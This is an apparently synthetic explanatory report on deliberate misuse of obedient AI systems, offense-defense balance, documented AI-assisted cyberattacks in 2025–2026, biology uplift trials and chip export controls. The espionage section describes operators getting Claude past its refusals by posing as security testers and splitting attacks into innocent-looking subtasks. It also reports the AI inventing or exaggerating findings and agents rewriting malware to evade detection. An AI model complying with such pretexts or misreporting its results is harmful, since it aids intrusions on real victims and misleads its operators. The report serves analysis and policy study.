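# Misuse of capable, controllable AI and what control over the chip supply can do about it

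## Why would AI that does what it is told be dangerous, and why look to chips?

Misuse of artificial intelligence is deliberate harm that a person, group or government does with the help of an AI system. Much writing on AI safety focuses on a different problem, in which a system pursues goals nobody gave it and escapes its operators' control. A controllable AI system does what its operators intend, whatever their purpose, and some operators intend harm. For example, a scammer may use voice-cloning software that works exactly as he wishes to trick a pensioner out of her savings. Controlling hardware may be part of the remedy. The most capable systems depend on large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the United States and some of its allies hope to limit who has the most powerful AI by restricting who gets the chips.

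Surveys of AI risk usually treat misuse and loss of control separately. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence up to December 2025 to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic effects such as those on jobs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the developer Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, in which the user is the adversary, from misalignment, in which the adversary is the AI system, which takes actions that its developer did not intend. These problems can overlap, since a person could instruct a system to break free of human control, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap too. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Making a system follow instructions more faithfully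 does not stop people from giving it harmful ones.

### How a model is made and used

A current AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets those weights. In the first stage, which uses the most computation, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Later the developer uses chosen examples and rewards to steer the model towards useful behaviour, which includes following instructions and declining some of them. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time somebody asks it a question.

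Both need compute, the computing power for AI that chips in data centres supply. An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic large models need. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs roughly a thousand trillion (10^15) of these operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A developer running 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of top speed would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

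Using a finished model takes far less computation than training it. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per weight for each word-fragment it writes. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 fragments, which is a fifth of a second's work for one H100 at top speed. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which can multiply the computation many times over, but a single request still takes a tiny fraction of what training does. A shortage of chips therefore hinders someone who wants to train a leading model much more than someone who wants to ask an existing one for help.

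### Controllable by whom?

"Alignment" is the usual word for making AI behave as people intend, but it doesn't specify which people. Bengio and colleagues' glossary lists developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as candidates, and these can want different things. Google DeepMind defines misuse as a user causing harm "against the intent of the developer", which covers a criminal with a chatbot account but not a security ministry that trains its own model to pick out dissidents. The ministry is both developer and user, and the model does what it intends. Misuse in the wider sense of deliberate harm includes the ministry's use.

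When the developer and the user are different parties, the developer's ability to prevent misuse depends largely on how the user reaches the model. With hosted access, the weights stay in a data centre controlled by the developer or its partner, and the user sends requests over the internet. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, and fix a fault for all users at once. However, the *International AI Safety Report*'s interim update (Bengio, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, although models had become more resistant over the year.

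An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. A hostile user can retrain the model on harmful examples, remove the code that blocks certain requests, and run it unmonitored on private machines. Websites that host models can delete a dangerous file, which hinders casual users, but no one can recall the copies already downloaded. Open weights also have real benefits, for instance for researchers without large budgets and people who do not want to send sensitive data to a third party. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests. If that lag persists, a refusal built into a company's hosted frontier model (one among the most capable at a given time) delays misuse by some months, until somebody can download a model with similar ability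 and remove the refusal.

Control can also change hands without anyone choosing to release a model. Thieves could copy the weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. An insider could tamper with training so that the model serves a hidden purpose, though researchers have so far demonstrated this only with simple purposes.

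### Why better control does not remove misuse

The argument has three steps. Better control makes an AI system more useful to every operator, some operators intend harm, and a capable system reduces the skill and labour needed to cause it. The second step needs little defence, but the first and third need more.

An AI assistant that loses its place halfway through a task or invents facts is less useful to criminals as well as to honest customers, so fixing those faults helps both. In 2025, people using AI to break into computers still had to step in when it ran irrelevant commands or could not recover from small errors. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) extend this point to future AI agents with general intelligence, arguing that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that this tradeoff is not inevitable,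 because an alignment method could in principle leave the misuse risk unchanged. One example might be a model that held to its developer's values against the wishes of a malicious user. But the developer would still control such a model, so it would protect others only while the developer meant well and kept possession of the weights.

The third step is about uplift, meaning how much better someone does a task with AI than with the other tools they would have had. Fraud and fake imagery are the clearest cases. Bengio and colleagues report that many tools for making fake content are free or cheap and need no technical expertise. In one study they cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. Impostors have persuaded executives to transfer millions. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated intimate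 images of them without their consent. These figures show that harm occurs but do not measure how much of it AI added. Nobody has systematic data on how common or severe such harm is, partly because embarrassed victims and institutions often keep quiet.

The evidence on other kinds of misuse is just as uneven. In experiments, AI-generated content shifts people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do, but documented use of AI for manipulation outside the laboratory was not widespread. Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in computer attacks, mostly to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice with biological or chemical weapons, which is better evidence of the tests' limits than of the size of the danger. All of this evidence predates the models of 2026.

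### The general form of the argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally on their territory, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He defines devastation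 as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main illustration imagines that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Hundreds of people among billions, each wanting to destroy a city, would be enough to end civilisation. He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can cause mass destruction and have an incentive to do it, even without unusual motives, as in an arms race where whichever side strikes first survives. The two types correspond loosely to misuse by non-state actors (people or groups without a government behind them) and misuse by governments.

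Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not show that AI is a black ball, and recorded misuse of AI falls very far below his threshold. His paper is useful here because it lays out what would determine whether AI is a black ball: how destructive the misuse would be, how easy it would be, how many people could do it, and how many would.

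### Do defenders keep up?

One reply is that defenders get the same tools. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) considers whether a technology helps makers of bioweapons more than makers of vaccines, and argues that new technology rarely shifts the balance, partly because deaths in conflict show no apparent long-run trend. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. That seems right, since deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight, and a weapon so one-sided that its victims surrendered at once would cause few deaths.

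Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer something more exact. They ask what happens to the balance when both sides invest more, which is roughly what better AI tools amount to. In their model of software attacks, a system contains N unknown flaws. Attacker and defender each search at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender D, the attacker can expect this many usable flaws:

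min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of flaws that only the attacker finds is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides search with equal effort. At low effort they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. The attacker's advantage peaks when each side finds half the flaws, then shrinks as the defender misses fewer of them.

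The result depends on two conditions, that the defender can cover every point of attack and that full cover at a point stops the attack there. Missile defence probably fails the first condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship cannot launch large numbers of them at once without their getting in each other's way. The table's missile column assumes, for illustration, that each side fires the same number, that an interceptor works 90 per cent of the time, and that every missile that gets through hits.

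| Effort on each side | Usable software flaws (of 10) | Missile hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

So defenders can gain the same tools as attackers and still end up worse off, temporarily or permanently. For software, the model suggests that defenders will do worse at first and better later, but some of its assumptions favour them. It assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest and that every flaw the defender finds is fixed. The result also assumes that both sides spend equal effort, which is doubtful. If the attacker spends eight units of effort and the defender two, the attacker can expect 6.4 usable flaws, compared with 0.4 if the numbers are reversed. Bengio and colleagues note that operators of critical systems hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers do not, which is a reason to expect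 some imbalance. However, if everyone searches with similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours defence.

They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and it is doubtful that their conditions hold there, since nobody can protect a whole population overnight.

Data on costs would largely settle the question for software. The data would need to show what an attacker must spend to obtain a working flaw in a well-maintained system, what the defender spends, and how long ordinary organisations take to install a repair. If attackers' costs fell while defenders spent as much as before, the objection would fail, but it would be much stronger if attackers' costs rose. For disease, the relevant comparison is between how fast an engineered pathogen could spread and how fast health services could detect it and then design, make and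 distribute a countermeasure.

### How rare is intent?

Hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder, and few of those who do could manage it. Bostrom argues that the danger grows as more people gain the ability. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out such an attack. If 1,000 people have the skill, the expected number of willing and able attackers is 0.001. If a new tool gives the skill to 100 million people, the expected number is 100. This calculation assumes that skill and willingness are independent. In practice, there have probably been fewer attackers than it implies, because long scientific training tends to select people with something to lose. That protection would weaken if the skill came from a machine.

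The risk also depends on how much damage each weapon can do. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people can make a weapon with a year of work. If the weapon is a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive even though such projects were possible. If it is a pathogen, a single release could kill billions. Some groups have sought nuclear and biological weapons, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and Bostrom thinks these two would likely have used them.

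In a reply to Bostrom that is also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if technology were steadily making small groups more destructive, some data series on harm from guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking ought to show it, and he has yet to see one. This is a fair challenge, though a series for very rare and very large events could look flat until the first one happened. We might learn more from records of failed plots, if someone sorted them by what the plotters lacked. AI could matter a great deal to plotters who had the will and the materials but not the skill, though advice from a model changes little for those who could not get the materials. Controlled trials of uplift would test the same point directly.

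The objection is weak when applied to ordinary crime or to states. Fraud is profitable, so many people intend to commit it. Governments that watch or silence their citizens have familiar motives, including the wish to seize or keep power.

### Why chips?

Bostrom's nuclear story also suggests where to look for a remedy. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state actor ever has. If the ingredients had been glass, metal and batteries, governments would have had to watch everybody. For biology, Bostrom suggests the narrower measure of restricting who can buy DNA synthesis machines and having a few closely monitored companies provide synthesis as a service.

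AI may have a comparable ingredient in its chips, which are physical objects that few firms can make and that a seller can count and withhold. The other ingredients are harder to withhold, because ideas spread through papers and employees, much of the training data comes from the open internet, and anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls for strict export controls on critical hardware, specifically in response to the danger that large actors will use AI to build a global totalitarian order. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI developer with Chinese competitors, so he has an interest in such controls, though the advice may still be good.

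The comparison with uranium is loose. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas one training run yields a model that people can copy without limit and run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Chips also have both harmless and harmful uses, so no government can simply ban them. Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation and methods that spread training across many sites have already made some projects less dependent on large concentrations of compute. A limit on chips might well slow a state that wants to train its own frontier model without affecting a telephone fraudster.

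Whether trying to limit misuse through the chip supply is worth the drawbacks depends on two questions. How much more harm do people do with AI that obeys them than they would have done without it? And can governments use the chip supply, within the next few years, to see or limit who has the computing power to do worse?

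## How much does AI help people who attack computer systems?

Breaking into an organisation's computers takes several kinds of work. Attackers choose a target and map the systems it exposes to the internet. They get in, usually by tricking an employee, using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in the software. The first machine they reach rarely holds what they want, so they look for more passwords and move from machine to machine, which security specialists call lateral movement. Then they copy data out and use it for spying or extortion, or sell it. They try not to set off alarms at any stage. Few people have the skills to do this, and they used to do nearly all of it by hand.

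AI can write malware (hostile software) or explain an unfamiliar system to an attacker who does the rest. It can also work as an agent, in which case someone connects the model to software tools so that it can run a command, read the result and choose what to try next, for hours if necessary.

Much of what outsiders know about AI-assisted attacks comes from AI developers, who can see what their customers ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious use of its Claude models. Sixty-nine per cent had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and 65 per cent had used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it for lateral movement. Many would-be intruders never get far enough to need lateral movement, so the low figure is not evidence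 that AI is bad at it. Over the year, use shifted somewhat from building tools towards working inside victims' networks.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share rated medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks worked.

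The table below shows who did what in the most automated attacks Anthropic has described, which appear in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Gathered public information, drew up lists | Chose whom to attack |
| Mapping systems | Worked alone, on many targets at once | Very little |
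| Getting in | Found flaws, wrote and tested attack code, ran fraudulent email campaigns | Approved the attack, in some groups |
| Lateral movement | Tried stolen passwords and mapped the network, often alone | Approved access to sensitive systems, in some groups |
| Copying and sorting data | Worked alone for hours | Decided what to take, reviewed the results |
| Using the data | Built tools to search it | Spied, extorted or sold |
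| Reporting accurately | Did badly in 2025, with exaggerated and invented findings | Checked the claims |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

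Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for security firms testing clients' defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Going through a stolen database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's. People decided whether to start an attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

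Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This figure measures the AI's share of the labour, not its uplift. A well-funded state group could probably have carried out the same intrusions with more staff, since the intrusions relied mostly on free, publicly available tools. The group seems to have gained the ability to attack many organisations at once with few people. However, the AI sometimes reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

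### Spies, criminals and an activist in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The largest state-linked hacking case involved a group whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

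The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days with Claude working out how the product was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. People still made each targeting decision, but the group's agents watched for signs that security products had recognised its malware, and rewrote the malware until those products no longer recognised it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, who could once slow an attacker down by learning to recognise his tools. It qualifies this claim with "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how much longer the malware survived.

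Anthropic linked several criminal operators to ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker used one stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

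In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included donor and member records and about 140,000 entries listing people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the activist then built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement.

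Anthropic also found a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that targeted about fifty organisations and used AI agents to search for unknown software flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not say which government, if any, was behind it.

Anthropic sees only its own customers, but Google's investigators describe the same trend. In February 2026 Google found attackers only "beginning to show interest" in building agents. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards industrial-scale use. CyberInsider reported that by September Google had a case in which an intruder got into an organisation's cloud account and combined a coding chatbot with a prompt and prepared instructions for agents. The intruder built and launched a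 password-theft campaign in under six hours, and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported that it captured thousands of third parties' credentials.

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) explains how to defend against intruders who use agent software designed for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points). Such software is dual-use, meaning it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Some of it is free to download, and newcomers who use it can skip much of the engineering that the 2025 espionage group had to do itself.

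In November Google reported that agent-based attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes its main example, a Russian-speaking group whose system, exploit_agent, ran what Google considers the first fully automated cyberattack. The tools were fast but left plenty of traces for investigators. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that both state-backed and criminal groups are adopting systems of several agents.

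Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Tenable sells security products and has an interest in alarming cases, but the victim's government confirmed this attack. Claims that an attack is the "first" of its kind depend on the definition, and Anthropic had already described the 2025 campaign as the first to run largely without human intervention at scale.

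### How capable a model do attackers need?

None of these attackers needed the best AI available. Anthropic found that the misuse it disrupted involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving its strongest classes, Fable and Mythos, was distillation. The attackers used stolen passwords and fraudulent emails and exploited unpatched software, and Anthropic judges that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by less than a year, then by about August 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as those in these cases and use it without a company monitoring them.

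Stronger models could still help attackers. Anthropic says its safeguards make Mythos much less useful for harmful hacking, so some attackers may have avoided it for that reason, and others may have used it without being detected. At least one criminal badly wanted a better model. A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed.

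Controlled tests give a better idea of what stronger models can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Among seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, the best run completed 22 steps. AISI then tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

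Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but they show that both can complete a long attack. How much that matters outside the laboratory depends on the consequences of failure. If a model succeeds three times in ten, and each attempt is independent, five attempts will produce at least one success about 83 per cent of the time. Failures have no consequences on AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. At a real company, a competent security team might notice the first failed attempt and lock the intruder out. The ranges are therefore more like badly guarded networks than well-guarded ones, though a great many real networks are badly guarded.

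AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the faster trend, and AISI was unsure whether they represented a one-off jump or a new pace.

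Models also do better in these tests when they are allowed more computation. Among the earlier models, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million word-fragments improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no extra expertise from the operator. So attackers can, to some extent, get more skill from a model by paying for more computation. Many do not pay for it. The activist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software charge AI use to a customer's account. SecurityBrief US reported an intrusion, described by Google, in which the attacker switched on AI services in the victim's cloud account and asked for a larger allowance of graphics hardware to run them.

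### How representative are these cases?

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones and warns that they are not typical misuse. Martin points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures for how much misuse it detects. Without them, nobody can tell from these reports how common such attacks are, or whether the rise over 2026 is partly due to closer monitoring. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", but the article's headline, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, presents this as an assumption.

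The bias runs in both directions. A company that sells both AI and the means to defend against it may gain from dramatic stories, but admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, told his followers that the public knows about the Claude cases only because Anthropic investigated them, and that companies will stop sharing such findings unless they are rewarded for it or required to do it. Developers also have no logs of attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

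The larger gap in the evidence is that none of the published cases compares what the attackers did with what the same people would have managed without AI. The activist's campaign suggests that AI helped, because one person rarely breaks into 14 organisations and builds a search engine for the stolen data in a few months, but some gifted individuals did comparable things before. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more automation does not reliably mean more harm. Better evidence would come from experiments like the one in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. That trial, commissioned by AISI, gave AI tools to half of 157 participants and set everyone hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Repeating it with the models of late 2026,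 and with defenders in the network, would be much more useful than another dozen case studies.

### Defenders with the same tools

AI that finds software flaws helps the people who maintain software as well as the undergraduates in Hunan. Over two weeks, staff at AISI used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Developers can also favour defenders, as long as they host the model. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic automatically blocks prohibited requests to its most capable models, with a verification programme that lets security professionals continue work that would otherwise look suspicious.

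AISI had engineers on hand to repair the flaws the models found. Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result for software depends on such repairs happening everywhere. Small companies are unlikely to repair servers they have forgotten about, and AI also makes those servers easier for attackers to find.

### What states and non-state actors gained

The Russia-linked group already had skilled operators. AI let them do more at once, keep their malware hidden with less effort and process hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data that analysts would otherwise have had to sort. The 2025 campaign fits the same pattern. These advantages matter in espionage, where groups usually steal more material than their people can read, but they extend what such groups could already do.

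Non-state actors seem to have gained more relative to where they started. The activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates ran campaigns against many victims that, in Anthropic's judgement, would have needed teams of skilled operators a year earlier. Cheaper labour also changes which targets are worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small firm succeeds one time in twenty and brings in $50,000 when it does, for an average return of $2,500 per attempt. If the labour costs $5,000 per attempt, a criminal would lose money on average. At $500, attacking the firm and thousands like it becomes profitable, even if they are no richer or worse defended than before.

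Anthropic goes further, and probably too far, in arguing that state and non-state attackers now differ mainly in intent, not sophistication. The Russia-linked group compromised hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach travelling officials and had malware for phones as well as computers, whereas the activist mostly got into ordinary websites. Both had access to the same commercial models, but that equality lasts only while states use the same models as everyone else.

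## How much does AI help people who want to make biological weapons?

For most of the steps in making and using a biological weapon, an AI model can only give advice. A person has to obtain materials, work with living organisms or toxins without ruining them, and find a way to spread the result. An AI agent can carry out most of a computer attack by itself, by contrast, because everything it needs is on a network. No biological attack prepared with AI is publicly known, so the evidence on how much a model's advice helps comes mainly from experiments.

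To measure uplift, an experiment needs a control group of people who attempt the same work without AI. The organisers also need to choose at random who gets AI, since otherwise the keener or abler people might choose it and do better for that reason. In the largest laboratory trial so far, 69 per cent of the beginners who had AI learned to keep human cells growing, compared with 55 per cent of those who had only the internet.

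### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The figures for cell growing come from a trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, Active Site randomly divided 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without coaching. One group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. The other also had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

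Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The intermediate results look better for AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. It also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

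Only nine participants finished, so the trial can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, and the trial would almost certainly have detected an effect that large. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, the rate would rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a trial of this size would detect that only about 36 per cent of the time. It would detect a tripling of the odds 73 per cent of the time.

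Five near-beginners did all three core tasks with only the internet and about 156 hours of laboratory time, so the low completion rate does not mean that the work is beyond amateurs. They were still a long way from making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project.

### Why the same models did so well on computer tasks

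Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested work done entirely on computers. Their team, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Their share of correct answers was just over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times the share of about 5 per cent for those with only the internet.

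Even so, novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets where the researchers could compare them. On one set of virology questions, the novices averaged 5 per cent with the internet and 28 per cent with AI, while the experts averaged 22 per cent. The experts had no more than half an hour per question, which may have held them back. On most problem sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices using AI, so the novices were not getting all they could from it. They were also poor judges of their answers. When novices with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, which would be a serious handicap for anyone relying on the answers in a laboratory.

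These results are compatible with Active Site's because a quiz question needs only one right answer, while a laboratory project fails if any stage fails. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the chance of having a sound plan from 50 to 90 per cent, but the manual work succeeds one time in ten however good the plan is. The chance of finishing rises only from 5 to 9 per cent, and a trial like Active Site's would usually not detect that difference.

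The manual work requires what biologists call tacit knowledge, or skill that people gain through practice, such as recognizing unhealthy cells by eye. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that such skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Lack of manual skill does not explain all the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. Sixty people requested materials for the DNA task, and only 12 succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But in their final attempts, 27 had used the wrong pieces of DNA and four more the wrong method, and the models had frequently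 given incorrect advice. The 12 who succeeded were therefore 41 per cent of the 29 people whose plan could have worked. That figure probably overstates how easy the manual part is, because people careful enough to choose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench.

Mak and several other SecureBio scientists consider the lack of tacit knowledge a weak defence. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since many more of the internet-only beginners learned to grow cells than the organisers had expected. But very few beginners mastered the other core tasks. Machines may take over part of the manual work in any case. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote the instructions for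 a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. An attacker would still need access to such a robot.

### Do the results still hold for the models of 2026?

The models in Active Site's laboratory trial are now about a year and a half old, and the estimate that AI helps by a factor of at most 2.6 applies only to them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. This seems likely, but beginners may still fail to follow better advice, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models.

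One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR, proposes running such trials about every six months. Four new frontier models came out during the first trial, which cost $1.9 million. He considers that affordable and thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run the trials.

The available 2026 results come from a test of planning on paper. In Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Mythos Preview, 33 PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

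The older trial may be most informative about open-weight models, because its participants, like users of those models, worked without filters. If open-weight models are still less than a year behind closed ones, anyone can now download a model at least as capable as what the participants had.

### What developers block, and what gets through

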